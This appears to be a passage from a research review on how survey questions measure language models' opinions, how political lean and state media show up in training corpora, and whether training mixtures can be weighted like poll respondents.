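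*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, an international counterpart with 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. Its score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country strongly agrees, a model that always answers "agree" scores as low as one that always answers "strongly disagree".

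Durmus and colleagues tested an assistant developed by Anthropic. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. Asked about sex between unmarried adults, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When asked how someone from Russia would answer, it gave that option 73.9%. Only about 31% of Russians give that answer, so the model's second response was further from Russian opinion than its first.

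### Order and label effects

All these comparisons assume that the model responds to the content of the options. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested this on 43 models with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters. The models answered 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a demographic survey by the US Census Bureau. Americans' answers split almost evenly between male and female when the survey asks their sex, but nearly all answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. Yet each base model spread its probability about as evenly on one question as on the other. All 43 models favoured whichever option was labelled "A", and the preference was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer.

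Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then repeated each question with the options in different orders and averaged the answers. The base models' averages were almost uniform on every question. The instruction-tuned models' averages varied more, but not consistently in the direction of the census. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census than to random answering on only 6 of the 25 questions.

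A model that always picks "A" will produce a uniform average across orderings. If there are four options, each carries that label in a quarter of the orderings and so receives 25% of the answers. In the earlier example, correcting for order would raise such a model's score from 0.67 to 0.83, even though its answers don't depend on the question.

A near-random model will also appear to represent some groups better than others. Random answering scores 0.97 against a group whose answers split 28/26/24/22 percent across four options, and 0.64 against a group whose answers split 70/20/7/3. Anyone comparing the two scores could wrongly conclude that the training data favoured the first group.

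Census questions are an odd test of this because a model has no sex or health insurance, so there is no reason for its answers to match the census. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in the opinion surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, where models scored highest against the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. Santurkar and colleagues had found that base models most resembled people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, and suggested that the models had learned from similar pools of internet writers. These groups also gave the most evenly spread answers in their demographic categories.

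Stated percentages have the same weakness. When Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their survey answers matched the percentages Olmo 3.1 32B stated, Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly across the options.

### Newer models and the effect of post-training

Order effects have become small in some recent models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that listing an option first raised its share by 2.1 percentage points on average, and that in 83% of model-question pairs, the model gave the same answer in all 33 draws. One of the models, GPT-5-mini, still showed order effects of up to 23 points.

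*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects in instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Consistency was the share of prompt variants that produced a model's most frequent answer to a question, so it cannot fall below 0.25 on a question with four options. On political and value questions, it averaged 0.89 across paraphrases but only 0.33 across different orders of the options. On factual questions, the averages were higher, at 0.94 and 0.49.

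Experiments on mixture weights are especially prone to bias toward particular answer labels or positions, because researchers can seldom afford to train large models for them. *RBCorr* (2026) found that smaller models use answer labels less evenly than larger ones, and base models less evenly than instruction-tuned ones. According to *GYROval* (2026), order bias remains when experimenters tell the model that the options are in random order or let it reason first, so they have to vary the order themselves.

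Some models also tend to agree, or to disagree, whatever the statement. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a personality test where three models endorsed both statements and their opposites, by up to 1.5 points on the answer scale. In *RBCorr*, models leaned moderately toward "no" on yes-or-no questions. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) scored 56 models twice on the same traits, once from items where agreement indicates the trait and once from items where it indicates the opposite. It concludes that the models' apparent consistency came from response bias rather than an underlying trait.

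The finding that models answer almost at random needs some revision for newer base models. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested three pairs of base and post-trained models on 59 of Pew's economic questions, comparing their answers with those of the US public and six groups within it. The table converts the average distances to the OpinionQA scale, on which random answering would score 0.81.

| Model | Sampled replies, base | Sampled replies, post-trained | Stated percentages, base | Stated percentages, post-trained |
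|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

When the models replied in their own words, the base versions did better than random answering and the post-trained versions did no better or worse. The base models' advantage was modest, and when measured by a distance that ignores the order of the options, they beat random answering in only 11 of 21 comparisons. But they reproduced differences between groups fairly well, which random answers would not do. Pairs of groups that disagree more in reality also tended to disagree more in the simulations (rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75), although the simulated differences were about 30% too small. Post-trained models made the differences about twice as large as they really are.

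Much of the gap between base and post-trained models came from repetition across replies. A post-trained model's replies shared 8 to 14 times as many word pairs with one another as a base model's did. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that post-training similarly reduced models' fit to human behaviour across model families and sizes, and that the reduction grew over successive generations of Qwen models.

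Base models are harder to test with questionnaires than instruction-tuned models. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) asked both kinds to rate short descriptions with a single number, and the base models gave far more invalid answers. If an experimenter gives more weight to a forum where people often post polls, the new model might handle lettered options better than the old one, which would change its survey answers even if its opinions stayed the same.

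Prompt style can also improve one measure of fit while making another worse. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict how 340 Americans answered two questions about vaccines, given six personal characteristics of each person. When the prompt resembled a formal survey record, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched individuals' confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety better, but its overall distribution of answers was further from the real one. On the other question, 4% of respondents disagreed that vaccines are safe, but Claude predicted 34% and GPT-5.4-mini predicted none. A quarter chose the neutral option, which all three models almost never predicted.

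### Correlations between answers

A model can match a population on every question and still misrepresent its members. Suppose half of a population supports rent control, half supports higher property taxes, and the same people support both. A model that decides each answer by a separate coin toss gets a perfect score on both questions, but half of its simulated respondents would support one policy and oppose the other, which nobody in the population does.

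Libovický treated each sampled conversation as one respondent and correlated the answers to every pair of questions. He then measured the distance between the model's table of correlations and a country's. Between real countries, this distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. The Mistral model whose sampled answers came close to American averages was 1.62 away from the American correlations. Its answers were too strongly correlated, as if each simulated person followed a rigid ideology. A Llama model that matched the averages less well was closer on the correlations, at 1.29.

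Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, using a comparison more relevant to training data. They took versions of a small model that other researchers had fine-tuned on Reddit posts by particular groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives, and compared them with the original model prompted to answer as a member of each group. Fine-tuning gave answer distributions closer to those in the World Values Survey than prompting did, but prompting did slightly better on the correlations between questions across the groups. Neither method came close to the human pattern of correlations.

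Developers can ignore these correlations between answers if they only want an assistant to give each answer about as often as the public does. The model must reproduce the correlations if developers want to claim that it represents the people in a population, because giving more weight to a community's writing is supposed to teach the model which opinions its members tend to hold together.

### Survey items and ordinary conversations

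Few people ask chatbots survey questions. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether their results would carry over to ordinary use, and later work gives reasons to doubt it. In a review of earlier studies, *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) notes that models answer the same political question differently when it is open-ended. It also warns that a model may recognize a closed question as a test, though it does not establish that this changes the answer.

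*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to a standard questionnaire on ten basic values, such as security, tradition and benevolence, with their choices in 3,000 situations taken from Reddit posts asking for advice. In each situation, the model chose among four actions that expressed different values. Across ten models, the correlation between the questionnaire answers and the choices averaged only 0.32. Rewording the prompt also changed the questionnaire results more, by 9.3% on average compared with 2.5% for the choices.

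This doesn't make the questionnaire worthless, since the two tests correlated at just 0.41 among the 47 people who took both. The choices are also an imperfect measure. The ten models' choice profiles correlated with one another at 0.99 or more, and with the average human profile at 0.99. The models may share the same values, or some of the actions may have been better advice regardless of the adviser's values. In the second case, the test would respond only weakly to a change in training data.

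The opinions a model expresses also depend on the task it is given. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between pairs of countries on traits such as "has cooler people", and between pairs of outcomes that put different values in conflict. The models made these choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no surrounding task. Country rankings differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons between two settings, and the setting had far more effect than paraphrasing or sampling temperature. The rates at which models traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a median factor of about 2.5. All five models favoured richer countries more when there was no surrounding task than they did on average, so a questionnaire alone would not have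 represented their typical answers.

The mixture formula suggests that the effect of reweighting also depends on the setting, so an experimenter who tests only one setting could miss most of the change or overstate it.

### Telling a change of opinion from a change of format

An experiment on mixture weights needs at least two models that differ only in those weights, with the same architecture, number of training tokens and later training. It also needs a second run with the original mixture weights and a different random seed, to show how much the answers vary by chance.

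Both models should answer every question with the options in several orders, and every statement should appear alongside its opposite. The experimenter can then separate opinion from the habit of agreeing. If a model agrees with a statement at rate a and with its opposite at rate b, and the habit adds the same amount to both, then

support = (a + 1 − b)/2 and agreement habit = (a + b − 1)/2.

Suppose the original model agrees half the time with each of two statements, "rent control is good policy" and "rent control is bad policy". After reweighting, it agrees with the first 62% of the time and with the second 58% of the time. An experimenter who tested only the first statement would report a 12-point shift toward rent control. The formulas give a 2-point shift in support, from 50% to 52%, and an agreement habit of 10 points.

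The experimenter also has to record how much probability each model gives to valid answers before rescaling. If that total drops from 90% to 30% from one model to another, the rescaled distributions no longer describe comparable behaviour. For the same reason, the experimenter has to count refusals separately.

A model can raise its representativeness score just by becoming less certain, so the score should be reported alongside the score for random answering and the average position of the model's answers on the scale. Spreading answers more evenly across the options usually moves that average toward the middle of the scale, and concentrating them usually moves it away, but neither usually moves it past the middle. The most informative questions are therefore those on which the average answers of the original model and the target population are on opposite sides of the middle.

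Finally, both models should write free-form replies to some ordinary requests that touch on the same subjects, and a coder should classify the replies without knowing which model wrote each one. If only the multiple-choice answers have changed, the experimenter has no good evidence that users would notice a difference.

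## Whose writing and whose views training corpora contain

A corpus can misrepresent a population because the wrong mix of people wrote it, or because the positions in it differ from the population's. Correcting one problem may leave the other in place. Articles about abortion might divide for and against in the same proportions as the public even if men wrote 80% of them. If men and women wrote half each, the split between for and against could still be badly wrong, because people who publish articles about abortion probably hold stronger views than people who don't.

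Researchers can read the views a text expresses directly from the text, but web pages rarely state the writer's age, sex or income. Studies of authorship have therefore relied on indirect evidence, such as a school's postcode or a website's description of its owner.

### Authors and quality filters

Developers use quality filters to discard much of the text in a web crawl. OpenAI filtered the data for GPT-3, its 2020 model, with a classifier trained to distinguish random web pages from Wikipedia, books and pages linked from the discussion site Reddit. The more a page resembled these reference texts, the more likely OpenAI was to keep it. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers, which they could match to census data by location.

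Schools in urban, wealthy and well-educated areas got higher scores, but each effect was small. With the other factors held constant, doubling local home values added about 1 percentage point to a school's average score, as did a 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree. A school in an entirely rural county scored about 7 points lower than one in an entirely urban county. Together, the coefficients imply that an urban school would score about 12 points higher than a rural one a quarter of its size, where homes cost a quarter as much and the share of adults with a degree is 40 points lower. Still, the regression explained only 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

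An article's subject mattered more to its score than the school's location. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Pieces containing "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower than others. A filter like this favours political writing over people's accounts of their own lives, and Wettig and colleagues later measured a similar increase in political text with a different filter. Articles from counties that voted more Democratic also scored higher, before any adjustment for wealth or education, so a filter meant to select good prose could also change the political balance. Articles from unreliable news outlets scored as high as those from reliable ones, so the filter did not select for accuracy.

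The reference texts are also skewed. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men, 59% were aged 18 to 29, 43% called themselves liberal, and 19% called themselves conservative. Reddit users chose the pages, but other people wrote them. In an open copy of the Reddit-linked collection, the BBC and the *Guardian* supplied the most pages, and 1% of sites supplied 75% of the total.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million English-language websites to find out who was behind ordinary sites. A classifier attributed three quarters of the sites to organizations. Among the individuals, people in the arts, design, entertainment and media were the largest occupational group. Most of the sites that named a location were in the United States or the United Kingdom.

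Lucy and colleagues then ran ten filters from real training pipelines on a page from each site. With a classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages, removing the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages removed 31% of home inspectors' pages, while keeping only the top 10% kept 43% of game developers' pages. Filters meant to keep only English text disproportionately removed pages from Asia. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe, although another classifier had already identified all the pages as probably English. Some of the removed pages had text in two languages, and others contained many local names that the filter mistook for another language. All ten filters date from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages do not describe the newest corpora.

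### State media by country and language

In a more recent audit, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found 118 million articles from state media (outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences) in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large open corpora of web text. They classed outlets with editorial independence, like the BBC, as independent and those without it, like Russia's RT, as controlled.

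In the English corpus, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages over the same period, so controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all English pages, while independent outlets fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. Li and colleagues attribute the last and steepest part of the change to publishers blocking web crawlers, which independent outlets did far more often. A developer who gave "state media" the same weight in both years would have trained on state media text that came mostly from independent outlets in 2013 and almost entirely from controlled ones in 2025.

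The percentages depend partly on which year's labels are used. Li and colleagues applied each outlet's 2025 classification to every year. With 2022 classifications, the controlled share rose from 33% to 82%. One large change came in 2025, when the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, was reclassified from independent to controlled.

State media make up a much larger share of the text in some smaller languages.

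| Language | State media, share of all pages | Controlled outlets, share of state media pages |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

Russian and Chinese also have many state media pages, but they have so much other text that state media's shares are only 1.0% and 0.2%. A developer who upsamples Belarusian text to represent Belarusians better will also amplify outlets that the Belarusian government controls. Those outlets presumably make up a larger share of political text in Belarusian than of all Belarusian text, although Li and colleagues did not measure this.

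How much a government publishes in English depends little on its country's population. Singapore's state media supplied almost twice as many English pages as China's. For a case study, Li and colleagues took 215,984 English articles from controlled Russian outlets and 4,066 from controlled Ukrainian ones. On most topics related to Crimea, the Russian articles supplied 95% to 99% of the statements of fact. Examples include a Russian statement that Crimea had "rejoined Russia" and a Ukrainian statement that Russia had annexed it. Li and colleagues did not train models on these articles, but they cite Waight and colleagues, who found that continued pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government.

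### Left- and right-leaning documents

For state media, the publisher's identity is a good clue to a document's position, but most documents have to be read. Ceron and colleagues sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each of six training datasets and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The labels follow American politics. For example, the instructions listed "death tax" as a right-leaning term and "estate tax" as a left-leaning one.

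| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation with the model's positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |
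| Olmo 3 example conversations | Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Olmo 3 answer pairs | Preference optimization | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, but the ratios are uncertain. On 2,923 news articles that people had labelled, the classifier identified 75% of the right-leaning articles and 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true ratios of left to right may be higher. The gap was smaller on 145 documents from Olmo's training data, where the classifier identified 89% of the right-leaning documents and 81% of the left-leaning ones.

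The classifier also labelled 14% of the neutral news articles as left- or right-leaning. Its error rate on ordinary web pages must be much lower, because it gave only 6% of Dolma 3 a political label. But even a 2% error rate on neutral pages would account for about a third of those labels. The test on Olmo's data included no neutral documents, so it can't rule this out.

Ceron and colleagues also checked the imbalance by matching web addresses to 94 popular American news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied between 80% and 86% of the matched documents in the three corpora that record addresses. However, 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) leaned left. The check therefore confirms that popular news sites lean left on this measure, but it provides little evidence about the rest of the corpus.

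Left- and right-leaning documents also differ in subject. Both often discussed the federal government, climate and China, but the left-leaning documents had more about minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and the right-leaning ones had more about markets, taxation, Christianity and guns. Doubling the weight of right-leaning documents would give the model more text about Christianity and guns as well as more conservative arguments about housing. The ratios also count documents, whereas mixture weights apply to tokens, and the ratio in tokens would be different if one side's documents were longer.

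For a finer measure, another model labelled documents as supporting or opposing each of eight policies. The score for a policy is

(supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing).

In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives a score of 0.59. For free-market economic policy, 397 documents were in support and 1,153 were opposed, for a score of −0.49. Documents on restricting immigration were almost evenly divided, with a score of −0.09. Two human annotators agreed closely when labeling views on environmental protection (Cohen's kappa of 0.89) but agreed much less on restraint in public spending (0.48).

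*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined 15 political topics in C4, an older corpus that also comes from a web crawl. It used language models to judge each document from several political viewpoints, since a socialist and a libertarian might read the same editorial differently. It found strong progressive leanings on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, which fits the results of Ceron and colleagues. But it found economic topics relatively balanced, while RefinedWeb had almost three documents against free-market policy for every one in favour. This may reflect a real difference between the corpora, but the two teams also defined topics and labelled documents differently. A developer setting weights from these measurements could conclude that economic text needs a large correction based on the RefinedWeb results, but hardly any based on the C4 results.

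### What the correlation of 0.88 can show

Ceron and colleagues scored the models on the same eight policies, using the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. They correlated each model's eight scores with those of its training data. The average correlation of 0.88 covers seven pairings of a model with a dataset, five of which involve versions of Olmo 3. Each correlation is very uncertain because it rests on only eight points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98 for Falcon 2, and for Pythia it runs from −0.09 to 0.93, which includes zero correlation. Ceron and colleagues attribute Pythia's result to its many invalid answers. If they are right, the result is weak evidence for or against a correlation.

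A base model learns its opinions only from its training data, so in one sense the data must be responsible for them. It is harder to determine whether the balance of openly political documents determines the model's answers, and how far those answers would move if a developer changed that balance. The correlation, measured across policies within one model, shows that a model tends to support the policies favored in its training documents. To learn what a different corpus would do, researchers need to compare models whose corpora contain different balances of opinion on the same policy, and existing corpora are too similar for that.

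If a model's scores correlate at 0.88 with its own corpus, and that corpus correlates with another at 0.96, the average for these corpora, then the model's correlation with the other corpus has to lie between

0.88 × 0.96 ± √((1 − 0.88²)(1 − 0.96²)),

or between about 0.71 and 0.98. The model would therefore appear to match a corpus it had never seen, and might even match it better than its own.

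A shared political lean can also produce a high correlation without any match between individual policies. Support is the left-wing position for four of the eight policies, such as expanded welfare, and the right-wing position for the other four, such as restricted immigration. In the invented example below, each row stands for two policies, one of each type.

| Left-wing lean of documents | Left-wing lean of model | Scores where support is left-wing (documents, model) | Scores where support is right-wing (documents, model) |
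|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2 | −0.2, −0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2, 0.6 | −0.2, −0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2 | −0.6, −0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 | −0.6, −0.6 |

The correlation between the first two columns is zero, so the strength of the documents' lean on a policy does not predict the strength of the model's lean here. But the correlation across the eight support scores is 0.8, only because both the documents and the model lean left throughout. Some of the 0.88 could arise in the same way.

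Correlations also do not measure whether a model's scores are the same size as its corpus's. The two sets of scores would correlate perfectly even if the model's were all half as large, or all 0.3 higher. So a developer could not use even a perfect correlation to forecast how many points a new mixture would add to support for rent control.

The comparison between training stages has the same weakness. Ceron and colleagues take the small rise in Olmo 3's correlation with its data, from 0.91 after midtraining to 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning, as a sign that pretraining had already established the match. But the fine-tuning data favour the same side as the pretraining data on all eight policies, so the correlation would be high whichever stage had the greater effect on the model's opinions.

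The Pile and RefinedWeb differ significantly from both Olmo 3 datasets in the strength of their positions on open foreign policy and free-market economics. Researchers could check whether the models differ in the same direction, but they could not attribute a difference to the political text, because the three model families also differ in architecture and amount of training data.

### Models, corpora and the public on Supreme Court cases

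Since the corpora and the models both lean left, models might resemble some part of the public as closely as they resemble their training data. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) compared models with both, using 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. For each case, a survey had asked at least 1,500 Americans whether they agreed with the court's position. Xu and colleagues asked eight post-trained models the same questions, 30 times each. They also searched five corpora for documents about each case and had Llama 3 70B rate the documents' support for the court's position from 1 to 5. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a human annotator's.

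Writing about a court case can express views far from the public's. In *Lange v. California*, which concerned police entering private property without a warrant, 52% of survey respondents agreed with the court. The 57 documents about the case that Xu and colleagues retrieved from Dolma, an earlier version of Olmo's training corpus, had an average rating of 4.76 out of 5. Lawyers and civil liberties groups probably write much of the text about such cases.

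The models' answers generally correlated with the views in the corpora. Two versions of Olmo are the only models known to have trained on exactly the corpus tested, Dolma, and their answers correlated with it at 0.57 and 0.63. Neither version correlated significantly with the public as a whole, with Democrats or with Republicans, and a direct test confirmed that the correlations with Dolma were stronger. This is better evidence than a correlation across eight policies because it covers four times as many questions, and because if the models had only shared a general left-wing lean with the corpus, their answers should also have correlated with those of Democrats.

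Some models did not fit the pattern. BLOOMZ's answers had no significant correlation with the corpora closest to its training data, perhaps because it had also learned from text in other languages. T0's answers correlated significantly only with the public's. Llama 3 70B's answers correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, the closest publicly available approximation to its training data, and at 0.48 with Democrats' answers, a difference that could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues found no correlation between Olmo's answers and its post-training data, but the two post-training datasets had relevant documents for only 15 and 10 of the cases.

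GPT-4o's answers also correlated significantly with the positions expressed in Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR (another web corpus), and more strongly than with those of any group of survey respondents. OpenAI has not disclosed what data it used to train GPT-4o. The positions on the cases are similar across the three corpora, so a model trained on almost any large collection of English web text might have produced the same result.

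## Whether training text can be weighted like survey respondents

A developer who finds that a corpus leans away from the public could try to correct it the way a pollster corrects a sample. The pollster's calculation carries over to training text only if six premises hold:

1. The developer can assign each document to a group in the population.
2. The developer knows each group's share of the population.
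3. The corpus contains text from every group.
4. Within each group, people who write hold the same range of views as people who don't.
5. A text states the views its author holds.
6. The model's answers respond to the weights as a weighted average does.

Pollsters make similar assumptions about groups and respondents, and those assumptions are often wrong. But pollsters ask everyone the same question and calculate the average themselves, while a developer has to rely on whatever people chose to write and on training to do the averaging.

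### Matching documents to people

Suppose a forum thread about rent control contains a tenant's complaint, a landlord's reply that quotes half of it, and a press release from a housing charity. To weight the thread by age and education, a developer needs to know both for each writer. The press release has neither because it represents an organization rather than a person, and organizations probably run most websites, judging by the audit by Lucy and colleagues.

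When a document has a single author, a classifier can estimate the author's age, sex, income and education from the text. Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, did this for 6.06 million Twitter users from the words in their tweets. In tests on people who had reported their own characteristics, the age estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with the true ages, and the sex estimates were right 90% of the time. Income was much harder to estimate, with a correlation of 0.41, and the education classifier put only 62% of people in the right one of three categories. The estimates also bunched together. The median user in an average county was estimated to be 22 years old, whereas Pew's surveys implied about 29 for Twitter users nationally.

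It isn't clear that language models can reliably label the demographics of people who write online. *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* (Cerina and Duch, 2025) compared the labels that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and paid human workers gave the same 4,459 users of X. Their education labels showed no systematic agreement. In a sample of 1,000 people, replacing a human labeller with the model would move about 590 of them into the top income bracket. Nobody knows the users' real incomes, so either set of labels could be more accurate, but the two would give a developer very different weights. The model and the workers produced similar totals for how the users would vote in 2020, which suggests that political views are easier to infer from posts than income or education.

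Even perfect labels would not be enough to weight training text like survey respondents, because people who write more contribute more tokens to the corpus. Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, collected the tweets of Americans who had also answered their surveys. The 3,323 people who tweeted about Donald Trump sent 485,906 tweets about him, or 146 each on average. To give these people equal influence, a developer would have to identify each author's text across the corpus and divide its weight by how much that author wrote, which cannot be done with weights on whole sources.

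### Unknown shares and missing groups

A census gives the share of adults who have a degree, but if training text is grouped by source, there is no corresponding population share for a forum or an encyclopedia. Surveying the public about which sites they use wouldn't supply one, because people read plenty of things they disagree with.

If the groups consist of people, the developer is in the same position as a pollster. The United States has no official figures on party, and *Bounding MrP* (2026) points out that most governments leave it out of their censuses. Researchers can estimate some of the missing shares. For example, *PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) started from census groups defined by characteristics such as age, sex and income, and used a survey of 60,000 people to estimate how each group had voted in 2020.

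Many people write nothing that could be reweighted. Of the 15,160 valid Twitter accounts that Joseph and colleagues followed, only 52% had ever sent a tweet, and only 9% had sent one about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost any broad group, such as women over 65, will include some people who write, but a narrower group may have written nothing on a particular question. A pollster can use multilevel regression to estimate the opinions of a group with no respondents, as the Xbox study did, but a developer would need someone to write new text for the missing group, which goes beyond reweighting. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that outsiders can also add text to a corpus, so a group's apparent size may not reflect its real size.

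### What people write and what they think

Joseph and colleagues also compared 1,129 people's tweets with the same people's survey answers, which tests whether public writing shows what people think. In the surveys, 44% of respondents took a middle position on getting vaccinated, and 37% took one on lockdowns. When the researchers judged each person's position from their tweets, they identified almost none of the people in the middle.

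Timing explains part of the disagreement between people's survey answers and their tweets, because many people answered the survey while still deciding and tweeted later. But two survey answers from the same person agreed much more often than a survey answer and a tweet did, however much time had passed between them. Joseph and colleagues suspect that people tend to tweet once they have made up their minds. If so, undecided people are missing from the tweets of every demographic group, and weighting some groups more than others won't correct for that.

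Tweets could also suggest the opposite of a person's survey answer. Excluding people who gave middle answers, about 30% of those whose tweets looked pro-vaccine had said in the survey that they were extremely unlikely to get vaccinated. That figure is inflated because the researchers sampled similar numbers of people from each side. In the full survey, 43% were for and 14% against, and at those proportions the figure would be closer to 12%. Some of these people had changed their minds. Still, when tweets and surveys disagreed, the tweets consistently looked more liberal.

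Other tweets were sincere but didn't express a position on the policy. Many parents who complained about homeschooling during lockdowns still supported the lockdowns. A language model learns from the complaint, regardless of what its author would have told a pollster. Even with perfect demographic weights, the model would learn how the public writes about lockdowns, which may differ from what the public thinks of them.

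### Election and health estimates from weighted posts

Despite these problems, researchers have weighted social media users and obtained some accurate estimates. For the 2024 US presidential election, Cerina used GPT-4o to infer the characteristics and voting intentions of 1,054 X users from their profiles and recent posts. He filtered out organizations and bots, and searched for posts on trending topics as well as politics to reach people who seldom discuss politics. After he applied multilevel regression and poststratification, his estimates gave the correct winner in 50 of 51 contests (the states and the District of Columbia). Predicting that each contest would go as it had in 2020 would have been right in 45, so the posts, or the polling model built around them, added some accuracy.

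Cerina and Duch applied a similar method to the 2020 election. The table shows their typical error, and that of two benchmarks, in estimating the gap between the two main parties' vote shares in each state.

| Estimate | Typical error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 4,459 X users, labelled by the model from ten tweets each | 6 |
| 30,154 X users, labelled by the model from five tweets each | 10 |
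| X users labelled by human workers | 11 |
| FiveThirtyEight's forecast | 5 |
| 2016 results, all shifted by the true national change | 3 |

The best of the three X polls nearly matched a professional forecast, but Cerina and Duch had to correct for the way a person's chance of being on X depends on their politics, even within a demographic group. The correction requires the national vote shares, which they took from an average of FiveThirtyEight's national predictions. In simulations of this kind of selection, poststratification without the correction had about 9 points more bias than with a random sample. With the correction and the true national shares, the excess bias was 1.5 points. The posts therefore mainly showed how states differed, while conventional polls supplied the overall level. A developer who wants to know what the public thinks would first have to learn it from a survey.

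Giorgi and colleagues weighted Twitter users for a different purpose, to predict heart disease, suicide, life satisfaction and self-rated health in up to 2,038 US counties. They averaged the word frequencies of each county's users and used the averages in a regression. Without weights, the predictions correlated with the official figures at 0.640 on average. Poststratifying users by education raised this to 0.648, but poststratifying by age lowered it to 0.487, and raking on age, sex, income and education together gave 0.541.

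They traced the damage to estimates of users' characteristics that were bunched together and to extreme weights on groups with very few users. When they spread the estimates out to match Pew's figures and merged groups until each had at least 50 users, raking on income and education gave 0.674. Standard survey weights can make text less informative about a population when a classifier assigns people to groups, although corrections can turn the loss into a modest gain.

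In all of these studies, the researchers calculated the weighted averages themselves. None of them trained a language model on the weighted text.

### What an ideal predictor learns from a mixture

Training on a mixture amounts to picking source k with probability π_k and then drawing a text from that source's distribution, P_k. The probability that a text begins with prompt x and continues with y is therefore

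Σ_k π_k P_k(x) P_k(y | x).

Dividing by the total probability of the prompt, Σ_j π_j P_j(x), gives the formula for a perfect predictor of the mixture:

p(y | x) = Σ_k w_k(x) P_k(y | x), where w_k(x) = π_k P_k(x) / Σ_j π_j P_j(x).

The analogy with a survey is partly right, because the predictor's answer is a weighted average of the sources' answers. But a survey respondent has the same weight for every question, whereas a source's weight, w_k(x), changes with the prompt.

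Suppose that after a certain prompt about rent control, source A continues with support 80% of the time and source B 30% of the time. A developer changes the mixture from 90% A and 10% B to equal shares. If the prompt is equally likely to appear in either source, the model's support falls from

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%

to 55%. If the prompt is nine times likelier to appear in A, then A's weight in the formula starts at

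(0.9 × 9) / (0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.988

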